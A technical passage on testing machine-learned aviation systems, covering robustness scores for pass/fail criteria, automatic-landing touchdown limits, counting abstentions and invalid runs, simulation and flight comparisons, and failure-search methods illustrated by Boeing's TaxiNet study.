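A pass/fail result does not distinguish an aircraft that stayed within 0.1 metres of the centreline from one that strayed 1.49 metres from it. The robustness value, ρ (rho), measures how far a run was from the limit. It is positive when the run meets the criterion and negative when the run breaches it.

The calculation starts from the margin at each moment, m(t) = 1.5 − |CTE(t)|. For □, the program takes the smallest margin in the period. For ◊, it tries every permitted starting moment s and keeps the best result:

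ρ_always = min m(t), for t from 0 to 30

ρ_eventually = max over s from 0 to 10 of [min m(t), for t from s to 30]

Fremont and colleagues give only the "always" formula; the formula for ρ_eventually follows from the usual rules of the logic. A later s leaves out more of the early moments, so it cannot lower the minimum. The best s is therefore always 10, and ρ_eventually is the smallest margin between 10 and 30 seconds.

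Here are two made-up runs. Assume that the distance changes steadily between the times shown.

| Distance from centreline | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6.0 m | 2.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Run B | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 m | 1.7 m |

Run A starts outside the band, so φ_eventually applies. From the tenth second on, its largest distance is 1.1 metres, so ρ = 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4 and the run passes by 40 centimetres. Run B starts inside the band, so φ_always applies. Its largest distance is 1.7 metres, so ρ = −0.2 and the run fails.

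In run B, the aircraft was still drifting outwards when the run ended. If the tester had stopped the run after 20 seconds, ρ would have been +0.1 and the run would have passed. The length of the run is therefore part of the criterion, and a short run can miss the slow errors that are most dangerous.

The tester should also write down which sign means a pass. In their preprint, Fremont and colleagues described ρ for the "always" criterion as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 metres, which is positive when the run fails. The published version adds the missing minus sign.

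Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a brief excursion to 1.7 metres scores the same as twenty seconds there. When a criterion covers both position and heading, taking the smallest margin treats a metre as equal to a degree unless each margin is first divided by its own limit. Despite these limitations, the lowest robustness value is worth reporting for any suite that had no failures, because a suite whose closest run had 2 centimetres to spare is weaker evidence than one whose closest run had 90.

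### Touchdown limits for automatic landing

Under TaxiNet's criteria, a single breach makes a run a failure. The rules for conventional automatic landing, in which the aircraft follows radio guidance, instead combine each limit with a permitted frequency. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives these acceptable probabilities:

| Event at touchdown | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
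| Less than 60 m beyond the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| More than 823 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | – |
| More than 914 m beyond the threshold | – | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The "average" column applies when every variable, such as wind, weight and centre of gravity, follows its expected distribution. The "limit" column applies when one variable is at its worst value and the others still vary normally, though wind has its own adjustment. The "limit" column is close to a criterion for an edge case at the boundary of the ODD, and its permitted probability is ten times higher than in the "average" column. No column covers two variables at their worst together, so a tester who wants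 a figure for corner cases has to propose one.

Under these rules, one touchdown at 55 metres is outside the limit but does not by itself break the requirement, which restricts how often such landings happen. Test flights alone cannot demonstrate such a low rate, so applicants calculate it in simulation and typically fly 100 landings to validate the simulation.

The FAA sets the same 10⁻⁶ limit on the probability of landing short, long or too far to the side in nominal conditions, which it defines to include "rare normal" ones. It also defines a safe landing for use when analysing malfunctions, with a far limit of 3,000 feet for touchdown. The FAA converts this limit to 1,000 metres there and 900 metres elsewhere, although 3,000 feet is 914 metres. A touchdown at 950 metres would be safe under the first figure but unsafe under the other two, so a test plan should give each limit in only one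 unit.

Airlines that test automatic landing in service judge each flight against set criteria. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority, sets separate criteria for the approach and the landing, so one flight can count as a successful approach and a failed landing. The approach succeeds if speed and flight path stay within tolerance and no relevant system fails. For the landing to succeed, the aircraft must level out properly and then touch down between 60 and 900 metres from the threshold.

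A developer of a camera-based landing system could borrow the touchdown limits, since they describe where the aircraft lands, whatever sensor guided it. The FAA calls its basic criteria independent of the implementation, although the guidance covers only radio and satellite-based landing systems. The limits do not specify how precisely a network must locate the runway's corners, so the developer has to work that out from the geometry and the controller.

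### Refusals, takeovers and invalid runs

Some runs end without a clear pass or breach, most often because the component abstains. An output of "no runway in view" is correct in thick fog, but in clear air at 1,000 metres it means the crew has lost the function. If abstentions never count as failures, a component that abstains in every difficult scenario will have a perfect record.

The landing rules deal with this by treating a go-around (a broken-off landing) as a safe outcome and capping its rate separately. Over about 100 approaches, the FAA allows at most 5% to end in a go-around because of system failures or poor performance below 500 feet. EASA accepts up to 20% in a harsher test of head-up landing systems, which display guidance to a pilot. That test consists of 80 simulated approaches in limiting winds from eight directions.

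When a backup takes over and the aircraft stays within its limits, the record should show that the learned component failed and the system passed. In simulation, the tester can repeat the run with the backup switched off to see whether the aircraft would have exceeded its limits. If a safety pilot takes over in a real aircraft, nobody can know what would have happened, so the cautious choice is to count the takeover as a component failure.

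A simulator crash is evidence about the component only if the component caused it, for instance by issuing an impossible command. Discarding every crashed run could therefore discard failures. The tester should repeat the same scenario with the same settings and list it as unresolved if it crashes again. The Kosovo form is a model for such records because operators enter every attempted approach, including abandoned ones, with the cause coded as airborne equipment, ground facility, air traffic control or other.

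The right answer for a recorded flight may be unknown. If the reference position is accurate only to 0.3 metres, testers cannot tell whether an aircraft with a measured offset between 1.2 and 1.8 metres exceeded a 1.5-metre limit. Experts may also disagree about whether a runway was visible through haze. These runs belong in a separate category.

Together, these choices can substantially change the failure count. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 941 ordinary passes, 12 correct refusals, 19 unwarranted refusals, 14 takeovers by the backup, 9 simulator crashes and 5 runs with no known right answer. The aircraft was not shown to leave its limits in any of them.

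| What the developer counts as a failure | Failures | Runs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Proven breaches by the aircraft | 0 | 1,000 |
| Proven breaches, leaving out crashed and undecidable runs | 0 | 986 |
| Unwarranted refusals and takeovers as well | 33 | 986 |
| Crashed and undecidable runs as well | 47 | 1,000 |

This suite could be reported as having no failures or 47 failures in 1,000 scenarios, depending on what counts as a failure. If a developer publishes the number of runs in each category, readers can apply their own rule.

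Reclassifying one run can change how much testing is enough. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.113 Flight path and speed control* (2022) includes a pass-or-fail method for low-visibility approaches, which is meant to show with 90% confidence that no more than 5% fail. It requires 46 approaches if none fails, 78 if one does and 106 if two do. Only failures caused by tracking performance or airborne equipment count. If one approach in a team's first 50 goes badly, the team has finished if air traffic control caused the problem, but needs at least 28 more approaches if the equipment did.

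### A criterion for scenario GL-014

The landing-aid scenario GL-014, in which the sun's reflection covers the aiming point, still needs a pass criterion. The run lasts about 39 seconds. With illustrative limits, the rules could be:

| Outcome | How the tester records it |
|---|---|
| Position shown for at least 35 seconds and never wrong by more than 10 m sideways for over 1 second | Pass |
| Position wrong by more than 10 m for over 1 second without an alert | Failure, linked to hazard H-2 |
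| Position missing or marked unreliable for more than 4 seconds, with no unalerted error | Failure of availability, counted separately |
| Simulator stops, or the image contains no reflection | Invalid; repeat with the same settings |

The last row includes the missing reflection because a simulator may finish a run without producing the condition being tested. An easy run would then be recorded as a pass in severe glare.

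## Producing the test conditions in simulation and from recorded flights

The record for scenario GL-014 lists a time, a place, a flight path and a wet runway, but the network takes pixels as input. To run the scenario, the tester turns each entry into a simulator setting, an edit to a photograph or an instruction to a pilot. Every method adds its own errors, such as a badly drawn runway that makes a reliable network fail.

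| Method | What the tester can vary | Cost | Typical artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering in a simulator | Almost any entry in the record, including conditions too dangerous to fly | Seconds of computing per image, once the camera and airports are set up | Misplaced runways, repeated textures, weak or missing glare |
| Altering real photographs | Haze, darkness, dirt, added objects | Low, if suitable photographs exist | Wrong shadows, visible seams |
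| Replaying recordings | Only the choice of recording | Low for an existing archive, apart from labelling | Errors in the reference position; an aircraft that ignores the component's output |
| Real sensor on a test bench | Lamps, lens dirt, electronic faults | A laboratory and a physical model | Small scale, plain backgrounds, lamps unlike the sun |
| Staged flights | Flight path, airport, time of day | Aircraft and crew for every run | Safety margins that exclude the worst cases |

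### Rendering the scene

Bougacha and colleagues describe a typical way to turn a record into images. A text file gives the image size and the camera's field of view, then the position, attitude, runway and time for each image. Five image sources take this same file as input. Each source took 15 to 40 hours to produce roughly 30,000 images, or about two to five seconds per image. The file has no entries for standing water or lens dirt, so GL-014 would need extra settings. It would also need one of the two flight simulators among the five sources, because the other three are virtual globes, which lay satellite photographs over terrain and cannot show clouds or changing weather.

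The public database of runway corners was often wrong by several metres, on top of the offsets between image sources, so the team had to produce its own labels. They pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway end and removed bad views by hand. They then trained a detector on 500 labelled images to find the corners and calculated a separate set of coordinates for each source. Without this step, a tester may record a correct network output as a failure because the reference coordinates are wrong.

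Of about 147,000 planned images, roughly a quarter were unusable because the camera was inside a hillside or below ground, the runway was missing its markings, or its surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. Airports with steep terrain or poor imagery were probably affected most. The rejected scenarios stay on the list as untested.

The simulated camera also has to behave like the real one. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes how engineers at the Airbus innovation centre set up the X-Plane flight simulator to do this. They matched the real camera's resolution and lens, then used image filters to imitate exposure control and saturation in very bright areas. For GL-014, these filters matter as much as the runway model, because a camera that darkens the whole image in response to glare may hide markings that the glare does not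 cover.

A landing aid that combines a camera with motion sensors needs inputs that agree. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that uses one trajectory file to generate the motion-sensor readings, move the virtual cameras and supply the true position. The tester can then add a known sensor error and attribute any extra disagreement to it. If separate programs produced the images and the readings, a timing mismatch between them could look like a fault in the landing aid.

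### Altered photographs and replayed flights

Editing a real photograph preserves the camera's noise and the real ground. Because real recordings contain few aircraft flying straight towards the camera, Mäder (2025) added aircraft to images for a drone's collision-avoidance system using inpainting, in which a program fills part of an image with new content. *Filling the Gaps* (2024), a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude drone images, compared altered photographs, images stitched together from parts and simulator images as extra training data. Altered photographs looked especially promising when real data did not cover the whole ODD.

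The original photograph limits what an edit can do. A program can darken a dry runway and add a bright patch, but a believable reflection must also change the exposure of the rest of the image and stay at the correct angle as the aircraft descends. Programs that repaint simulated images in a realistic style may also remove the feature under test. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues found in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* that training first on simulated images helped in all their experiments, but repainting those images did not help in general. They had too few real runway images, so they could test the repainting only on street scenes.

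A replayed recording has real images and a real flight path, but the path is fixed. The next image is the same whether the component steers left or right. Replay is therefore an open-loop test and reveals only errors in the component's output.

Testers can also take only the flight path from a recording and render the images. Lindén and colleagues collected the positions that airliners broadcast while landing at Lisbon and recreated the views in X-Plane. They tried three ways of generating new positions. Two fitted bell curves to the recorded positions and lost the aircraft that had turned late towards the runway. The third moved each recorded point by a small random distance and kept some of these late turns. The third is the better choice for edge-scenario tests, because smooth curves tend to remove the unusual flights that testers want.

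In the recorded positions, aircraft close to the runway appeared on average about 8 metres to one side of the centreline, which Lindén and colleagues attributed to an inaccurate centreline position. GL-014 allows a sideways error of 10 metres, so an offset this large in the reference could change whether a system meets the limit.

They then varied the time of day, pitch, roll, yaw, cloud and airport one at a time. Changing the airport had the largest effect, partly because the networks had trained only on Lisbon. Still, the result suggests that a thousand weather variations at one airport may be an easier test than the same weather at many airports.

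### Test benches and staged flights

On a test bench, a real sensor views a physical model or a projected scene. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) tested a network on 77,077 infrared images from such a bench, each with a precisely known true position. The network had trained only on computer-drawn silhouettes of a drone. A bench includes sensor noise and electronic delays that a simulator may leave out. Bright light is harder to reproduce because an ordinary monitor is far dimmer than the sun, so GL-014 would need a strong lamp and a wet surface in front of the camera.

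For collision avoidance, companies also stage encounters in the air. Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (February 2023) reported that Daedalean had gathered 1.2 million images from 500 hours of flight video, including 7,000 encounters between two aircraft. One aircraft carried the cameras while the other flew towards it from different directions and at different heights and speeds. Daedalean does not appear to have published a later total.

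Each encounter gave 10 to 20 seconds of tracking at six images per second, or 60 to 120 images. The 7,000 encounters total 19 to 39 hours. Because consecutive images differ little, 7,000 is a better figure than 1.2 million for judging how many situations a detector has faced, and even those encounters may cover only a few aircraft types and regions.

Daedalean also flew difficult approaches in a joint project with the FAA. According to its chief executive, two flights with 18 approaches covered poor daylight, steep descents and sharp rolls, and the system found a runway outside its training set from almost three nautical miles away. Eighteen approaches can cover only a few combinations of these conditions.

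The crew can choose the flight path and time of day but must wait for the weather. At 50° north in late March, the sun sinks from 4° to 2° above the horizon in about 12 minutes, so there is time for perhaps two approaches in an evening, and only when a shower has just passed. Some encounters are also too dangerous to stage, such as flying a target aircraft on a true collision course, rather than just close by, to test whether the network detects it.

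### Filling the thin parts of the ODD

Before producing more images, the tester needs to know where existing ones are scarce. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 conference paper in which Hirschle and colleagues compared three measures of coverage. The convex hull ignores gaps inside its boundary, as Christensen and colleagues also found. Drawing a sphere around each data point gives a result that depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. Hirschle and colleagues therefore proposed kernel density estimation, which works better with many parameters and shows where the data are sparse.

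For one parameter, the calculation is:

N(x) = Σᵢ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

Here xᵢ is the value in image i, and h sets how far each image's influence reaches. N(x) is a weighted count of images, in which those close to x count almost fully and distant ones hardly at all. Dividing N(x) by a constant gives the usual density.

Suppose five images have sun angles of 12°, 40°, 42°, 45° and 50°, and h is 5°. N is 3.1 at 43°, 1.0 at 12° and 0.2 at 3°, so the next image should have a sun angle near 3°. With the same curves, the membership score of Christensen and colleagues would be almost 1 at both 12° and 43°, because one record is enough to include a condition in the ODD. Density still distinguishes conditions with one image from those with many. But the result depends on h: with h at 30°, N at 3° rises to 2.5 and the gap there almost disappears.

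The tester then generates images where N is low and repeats the calculation. Because impossible combinations also have a density near zero, each candidate must first pass the feasibility check in the scenario record.

Stefani and colleagues instead divide each parameter's range into intervals called bins. They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents, using 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. They used physical rules to exclude about 60% of the bin combinations, such as those in which two aircraft are seconds from passing but too far apart in height to collide. Each remaining combination without a data point becomes a new scenario.

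This gives a clear stopping rule, but it has limits that matter for camera systems. The method needs numerically ordered parameters, so "worn markings" and "partly hidden markings" have to be handled separately. Stefani and colleagues also point out that visiting a bin does not ensure that a fault there will show in the output.

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus and the French aerospace institute ISAE-SUPAERO, shows how much generated images can help. The researchers had 1,000 real images for training, all taken in daytime. They generated 10,000 more in X-Plane 12, half of them at night, and tested every network on real photographs from eight airports absent from the training data. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted boxes fit the runway closely.

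| Training images | Score on 200 real day images | Score on 200 real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The simulated night images nearly tripled the night score. The network trained on simulated images alone still scored 14 points lower at night than by day, even though its training data included night images. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of realism from that of variety, because the simulated images came from 199 airports and the real ones from 19.

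### Whether results carry over to flight

Chigot and colleagues measured how useful simulated images are for training. In a test suite, however, a scenario should produce the same result, pass or fail, in the simulator as in flight. A network can learn the shape of a runway from crude images, but testing it on those images may not reliably show whether it will cope with glare.

To check this, the tester flies a set of scenarios and records the aircraft's position, the light, the weather and the camera settings. The tester then recreates each flight in the simulator, runs the same network on the real and simulated images, and calculates the difference between the two errors for each scenario.

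Simulated and flight errors can have the same average even when they disagree on every scenario. Suppose four approaches have errors of 1, 2, 6 and 7 metres in simulation and 7, 6, 2 and 1 metres in flight. Both averages are 4 metres, but with a limit of 5 metres, the simulator gives the wrong pass/fail result for all four. The report should therefore give the spread of the paired differences and the number of scenarios where simulation and flight gave opposite results.

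Small aircraft provide two partial examples. For a camera-equipped quadrotor flying through gates, *FalconGym* (2025) reports an average position error of 26 centimetres in simulation and 27.3 in reality. These averages are close, but they could hide the kind of mismatch described above. *FalconWing* (2025) comes nearer to a matched test. Its researchers landed a small fixed-wing aircraft indoors ten times, then repeated each landing in simulation from the same starting state. The hall had no tracking system, so they coated the landing gear with powder and measured the marks it left on the runway. This let them compare touchdown points, but they had no record of the aircraft's true position during the rest of the flight.

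No published runway study appears to report matched flights and simulations on a full-size aircraft in edge conditions. Many studies instead compare how real and simulated images look, by measuring the distance between them in the features of a separate neural network. Zhu and colleagues note that the result depends on which network supplies the features, and that the overall distance can be small even when the simulated images miss relevant variation. They propose a measure that compares scenes by type of airport and stage of approach, but do not present it as a safety threshold. Comparing a system's errors in flight and in simulation gives more direct evidence, but requires a working system and data from both.

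*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) shows how badly simulated images can misrepresent a network's real error when the simulator renders light incorrectly. A network trained on simulated images to estimate a satellite's orientation was tested on images taken by a real camera on a bench. Dolgov used simulated images to set error regions that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. On the real images, they contained it 21–38% of the time under soft light and 9–15% under a lamp imitating direct sun. These numbers do not transfer to a good runway detector, because Dolgov deliberately chose a simple estimator whose average error was about 59° even on simulated images.

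The cause was that Dolgov's simulated images lacked the bright reflections, hard shadows and sensor saturation of the real ones. It is still relevant because GL-014 depends on two of these. Better training images and features reduced the error by 0.62 radians in simulation but by only 0.05 under the sun lamp, where the light was harshest.

Results may differ even between two simulators. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on X-Plane images, and it did well on X-Plane but poorly on the other four image sources. Chigot and colleagues also trained a network on X-Plane images, but theirs worked reasonably well on real photographs. The two teams used different detectors and image sets, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither result is enough to judge X-Plane in general. Running a scenario in a second simulator is an easy way to find results that depend on how the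 simulator draws the scene. Agreement between the two simulators is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same effect.

A developer who has matched flights should state the conditions in which the simulated and real results agree, for example "clear days, five airports, sun at least 15° from the camera axis, paired errors within 1 metre". GL-014, with the sun 3° from the axis, is outside that range. Edge scenarios often are, since testers simulate them because real examples are scarce. The tester can extend the range in steps by flying with the sun at 15°, 10° and 6° and checking whether the differences between simulation and flight grow. If they do, a pass at 3° in the simulator deserves little weight. The tester can at least check the simulated reflection against separate photographs of a wet runway taken from the ground.

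### Wind, faults and aerodynamic models

For testing a learned flight controller, realistic aircraft motion matters more than realistic images. Baomar and Bentley (2021), in *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners*, trained small neural networks to imitate an experienced captain and had them land a simulated airliner in severe crosswinds, gusts, wind shear and turbulence. They conclude that the system can handle weather beyond the abilities of modern autopilots and even experienced pilots. However, the captain's demonstrations and the tests both used X-Plane's model of the aircraft and the air. The system would need to be tested on a different model before the results could support strong conclusions about a real airliner.

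Simulators usually represent turbulence as random noise filtered to resemble the variations measured in real air, and a single gust as a smooth bump:

w(s) = (U/2) · (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H

Here w is the gust speed after the aircraft has flown a distance s into the gust, U is the peak speed and H is the distance to the peak. The tester should vary H as well as U. At 70 m/s, a gust with H of 107 metres lasts about three seconds, while one with H of 9 metres lasts about a quarter of a second. Baomar and Bentley's controller exchanged data with the simulator every 0.1 seconds, so it would receive only two or three readings during the short gust. If the real controller runs at another rate, the test should use that rate. Neither formula includes the disturbed air behind a hangar or a large aircraft, which needs its own model or a recording.

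Actuator faults are easy to add in simulation. For a jam, the program holds the control surface where it was when the fault began. For a partial loss, it multiplies each command by a factor such as 0.5, and for a weak actuator it limits how fast the surface can move. The time of the fault is also a parameter, because a rudder jam leaves minutes to react in cruise but only seconds just before touchdown. Structural damage is harder to simulate because losing part of a wing also changes the aircraft's lift, drag and balance.

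These changes expose the main limit of control simulation. A simulator calculates lift as L = ½ρV²S·C_L, where ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient. It looks up C_L in a table of values from wind-tunnel and flight tests. The table covers only a limited range of angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Beyond that range, the simulator either repeats the last value or continues the curve.

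Suppose a simulator's lift table ends at an angle of attack of 12°, where C_L is 1.5, and the program extends the line by 0.1 per degree. At 18° it uses a C_L of 2.1. A real wing might have stalled by then, with C_L down to 1.2. The simulated aircraft would have 75% more lift than the real one, so the controller might pass the scenario by recovering from an upset in which the real aircraft would keep falling.

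The tester can guard against this by recording the angle of attack, sideslip, speed and control-surface positions at every step and comparing them with the validated range. If a run leaves that range and then ends well, it counts as unresolved. If the aircraft breached a limit before leaving the range, the run still counts as a failure.

The tables are also uncertain within their range. A tester can repeat each scenario with the main coefficients, such as rudder effectiveness and pitch damping, raised and lowered by their stated uncertainty. If the controller passes only with the nominal values, a small error in the table could make it fail in flight.

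## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

A list of edge scenarios contains only conditions that somebody thought of. To find others, testers can use a program that varies the parameters of the ODD, runs each combination in a simulator and searches further around the combinations that bring the system closest to failing. Engineers call this falsification, because one failing run disproves the claim that the system always meets its criterion.

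*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any conditions that cause a failure. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real operation. Failure probability estimation estimates how often failures of any kind would occur. Finding a failure after 20 runs completes only the first task, because the failing conditions might occur every week or once in a century.

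All the methods in this section treat the system as a black box, meaning the program sets inputs and observes outputs without examining the network's weights. They therefore work for networks of any size if the simulator is fast enough.

### The search loop

For a taxiing system, the search runs as follows:

1. The tester gives each parameter a range, such as 0 to 2,000 metres for the starting point along the runway, and rules out impossible combinations.
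2. The program draws a value for every parameter, which gives a complete scenario.
3. The simulator runs the scenario with the network steering.
4. The program calculates the robustness value ρ, the margin by which the run met or missed its criterion.
5. The program stores the scenario and its ρ in a table and chooses the next scenario.
6. The loop repeats until the program finds a failure or uses up its budget of runs.

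The methods differ mainly in step 5, where some ignore the stored scores and others use them to decide where to search next. For methods that use the scores, ρ is much more useful than a pass/fail result. If three runs in a row pass with margins of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 metres, the search is probably approaching a failure, which three pass results alone would not show.

### Four ways to choose the next scenario

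Imagine a taxiing network that has trouble at one place on a 2,000-metre runway. If the aircraft starts x metres along the runway, the margin in metres is:

ρ = |x − 1,430| / 400 − 0.1

Runs fail when x is between 1,390 and 1,470, a range that covers 4% of the runway. The tester doesn't know the formula and sees only the margin of each completed run.

In random sampling, the program draws each x independently, so each run has a 4% chance of finding a failure. The first failure takes 25 runs on average. After 31 runs, there is still a 28% chance that the program has found none, because random points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others.

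Halton sampling spreads the points evenly. For one parameter, the program halves the range, then halves each half, and so on, which gives starting points of 1,000, 500, 1,500, 250 and 1,250 metres. The 29th run starts at 1,437.5 metres and fails. After 31 runs, the points are 62.5 metres apart, so any failing stretch longer than that must contain at least one of them. This guarantee weakens quickly as parameters are added, because dividing each of six parameters into 32 intervals gives about a billion combinations.

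The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest margins and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. Suppose the first eight runs start at 120, 430, 690, 880, 1,130, 1,310, 1,620 and 1,890 metres. All eight pass, and the lowest margins are at 1,310, 1,620 and 1,130 metres. A bell curve fitted to these three points has a mean of 1,353 metres and a standard deviation of 202 metres. A run drawn from this curve has a 15% chance of failing, so a second batch of eight has a 72% chance of at least one failure.

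Bayesian optimisation fits a model to all the results so far. The model predicts a margin for every untried x and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and the program runs the scenario whose margin could plausibly be lowest. In a simple version, the predicted margin follows a straight line between neighbouring runs, and the uncertainty grows by 0.2 metres for every 100 metres from the nearest run. With the same eight results, the model predicts a margin of 0.29 metres halfway between 1,310 and 1,620, with an uncertainty of 0.31 metres. The predicted margin minus the uncertainty is lower there than anywhere else on the runway, so the ninth run starts at 1,465 metres, and it fails.

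The example favours the two guided methods because the margin shrinks steadily towards the fault. If the margin were 1 metre everywhere else and dropped suddenly at 1,390 metres, the first eight runs would give no indication of where the fault was. The cross-entropy method would then keep three arbitrary points and might concentrate on a harmless part of the runway. Guided search works best when a system's performance worsens gradually before it fails, and testers cannot assume that a neural network's will.

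Some components give only a pass or a fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, adapted Bayesian optimisation to this case and applied it to a network that detects runways. Their model predicts the probability of failure at each point, and the program uses three rules to choose new runs:

- Run a scenario where the model is very uncertain.
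- Run one on the predicted border between passing and failing.
- Run one inside the predicted failure region, favouring conditions that are common in operation.

The first two rules favour common conditions early in the search and gradually drop this preference, so the program eventually explores rare ones too. According to Moss and colleagues, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than the alternatives and needed far fewer runs. In 2023 they were using it to supplement the FAA certification process for the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, their runway test varied only two parameters, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and an edge-scenario list has many more. Fitting the model also takes about a thousand times as much computation when the number of runs increases tenfold.

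### What the search found in TaxiNet

The 2020 study of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, remains one of the most complete published examples of a search for failures in an aircraft neural network. Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley a trained version without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After the first experiments, Boeing disclosed the training settings, and the Berkeley team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments to check that differences between the two teams' computers had not affected the results. The published figures come from the second round.

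Fremont and colleagues varied six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its sideways offset, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. They described the ranges in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. The VerifAI toolkit then sampled scenarios and ran them in X-Plane.

The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm. Two-thirds of the runs had no rain. The others had rain at 25% to 100% of the simulator's maximum, because X-Plane seemed to draw none below about 25%. These rainy runs used only cloud types that occur with rain. The aircraft started up to 2,000 metres down the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30° away from the runway's direction. The team at first included a tyre mark, but removed it when early experiments showed that it had almost no effect.

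Across more than 4,000 random scenarios, the aircraft met the criterion for returning to the centreline within 10 seconds in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. Random sampling was enough to find many failures, and explaining them was the harder task.

The team plotted ρ against each parameter. Almost every run passed in the late morning, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline, which the team attributed to dim light. Performance was similar along most of the runway but much worse for starting points between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft typically ended up around 30 metres outside its limit. An airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where both the centreline and the edge markings were hidden. Averaging the results over the whole runway would have concealed this failure, as would starting every test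 run elsewhere.

The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Too much light could not explain the afternoon result, because the network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. Comparing images from different times, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

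A separate experiment tested this explanation. It fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. The runs were then repeated with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance rose and fell sharply through the afternoon with shadows but stayed steady without them. This is stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

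The shadow also shows that a search can find scenarios a list might miss. A table of rare values would probably not include a clear afternoon, and a pilot asked for difficult conditions would probably not mention one.

Other failures occurred at good times of day and away from the crossing, and the team linked several of them to a large starting angle or offset. The reruns with the true position and heading showed that the network caused these failures too.

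### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original. They drew new scenarios from the program they had used for the search and took one image from each. For the Halton version, they spread the scenarios evenly instead of drawing them at random. They tested the new versions in about 4,000 runs, as they had the original.

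| Training images | Runs that met the criterion | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The dependence on time of day and cloud disappeared. The one-point difference between the random and Halton versions in the middle column could be due to chance, but the drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in the last column is not due to sampling chance. Because the study reports one network of each kind, ordinary variation between training runs could still account for part of the drop.

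Both versions still had trouble at the crossing. The team therefore changed the mix of training images so that half came from 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway, up from a fifth, and 35% came from the first 400 metres, where the network had also been weak. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The improved overall score hid the fact that this version did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The number of images was fixed, so the extra ones from the crossing had replaced images from elsewhere.

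The team had written this new mix by hand. To check whether a guided search could find the weak places without help, they also applied the cross-entropy method to the network retrained on random images. After about 1,200 runs, the search was drawing 79% of its scenarios from 1,400 to 1,600 metres, 16% from 1,200 to 1,400 metres and 5% from the first 200 metres, the same places that the plots had shown.

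Adding failures to the training set did not always help. Starting from the network that had passed 82% of its runs, the team trained three copies further, each with 20% more images:

- Extra images of ordinary variety raised the pass rate to 85%.
- Extra images from the cross-entropy search left it at 82%.
- Extra images from the crossing alone lowered it to 73%.

A developer who trains a system on the failures found by a search may make it worse overall. After any retraining, the tester needs to run the whole search again. The old failing scenarios are no longer an independent check, because the developer used them to train the new network. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

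### Camera faults and dirt on the lens

The TaxiNet search assumed a working camera. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, examines a similar centreline-tracking system with a faulty camera. It uses SYSAI, a NASA tool that also fits a model to completed runs and uses that model to choose the next run. SYSAI favours scenarios near the border between safe and unsafe behaviour, so the model becomes detailed there and stays rough where behaviour is clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

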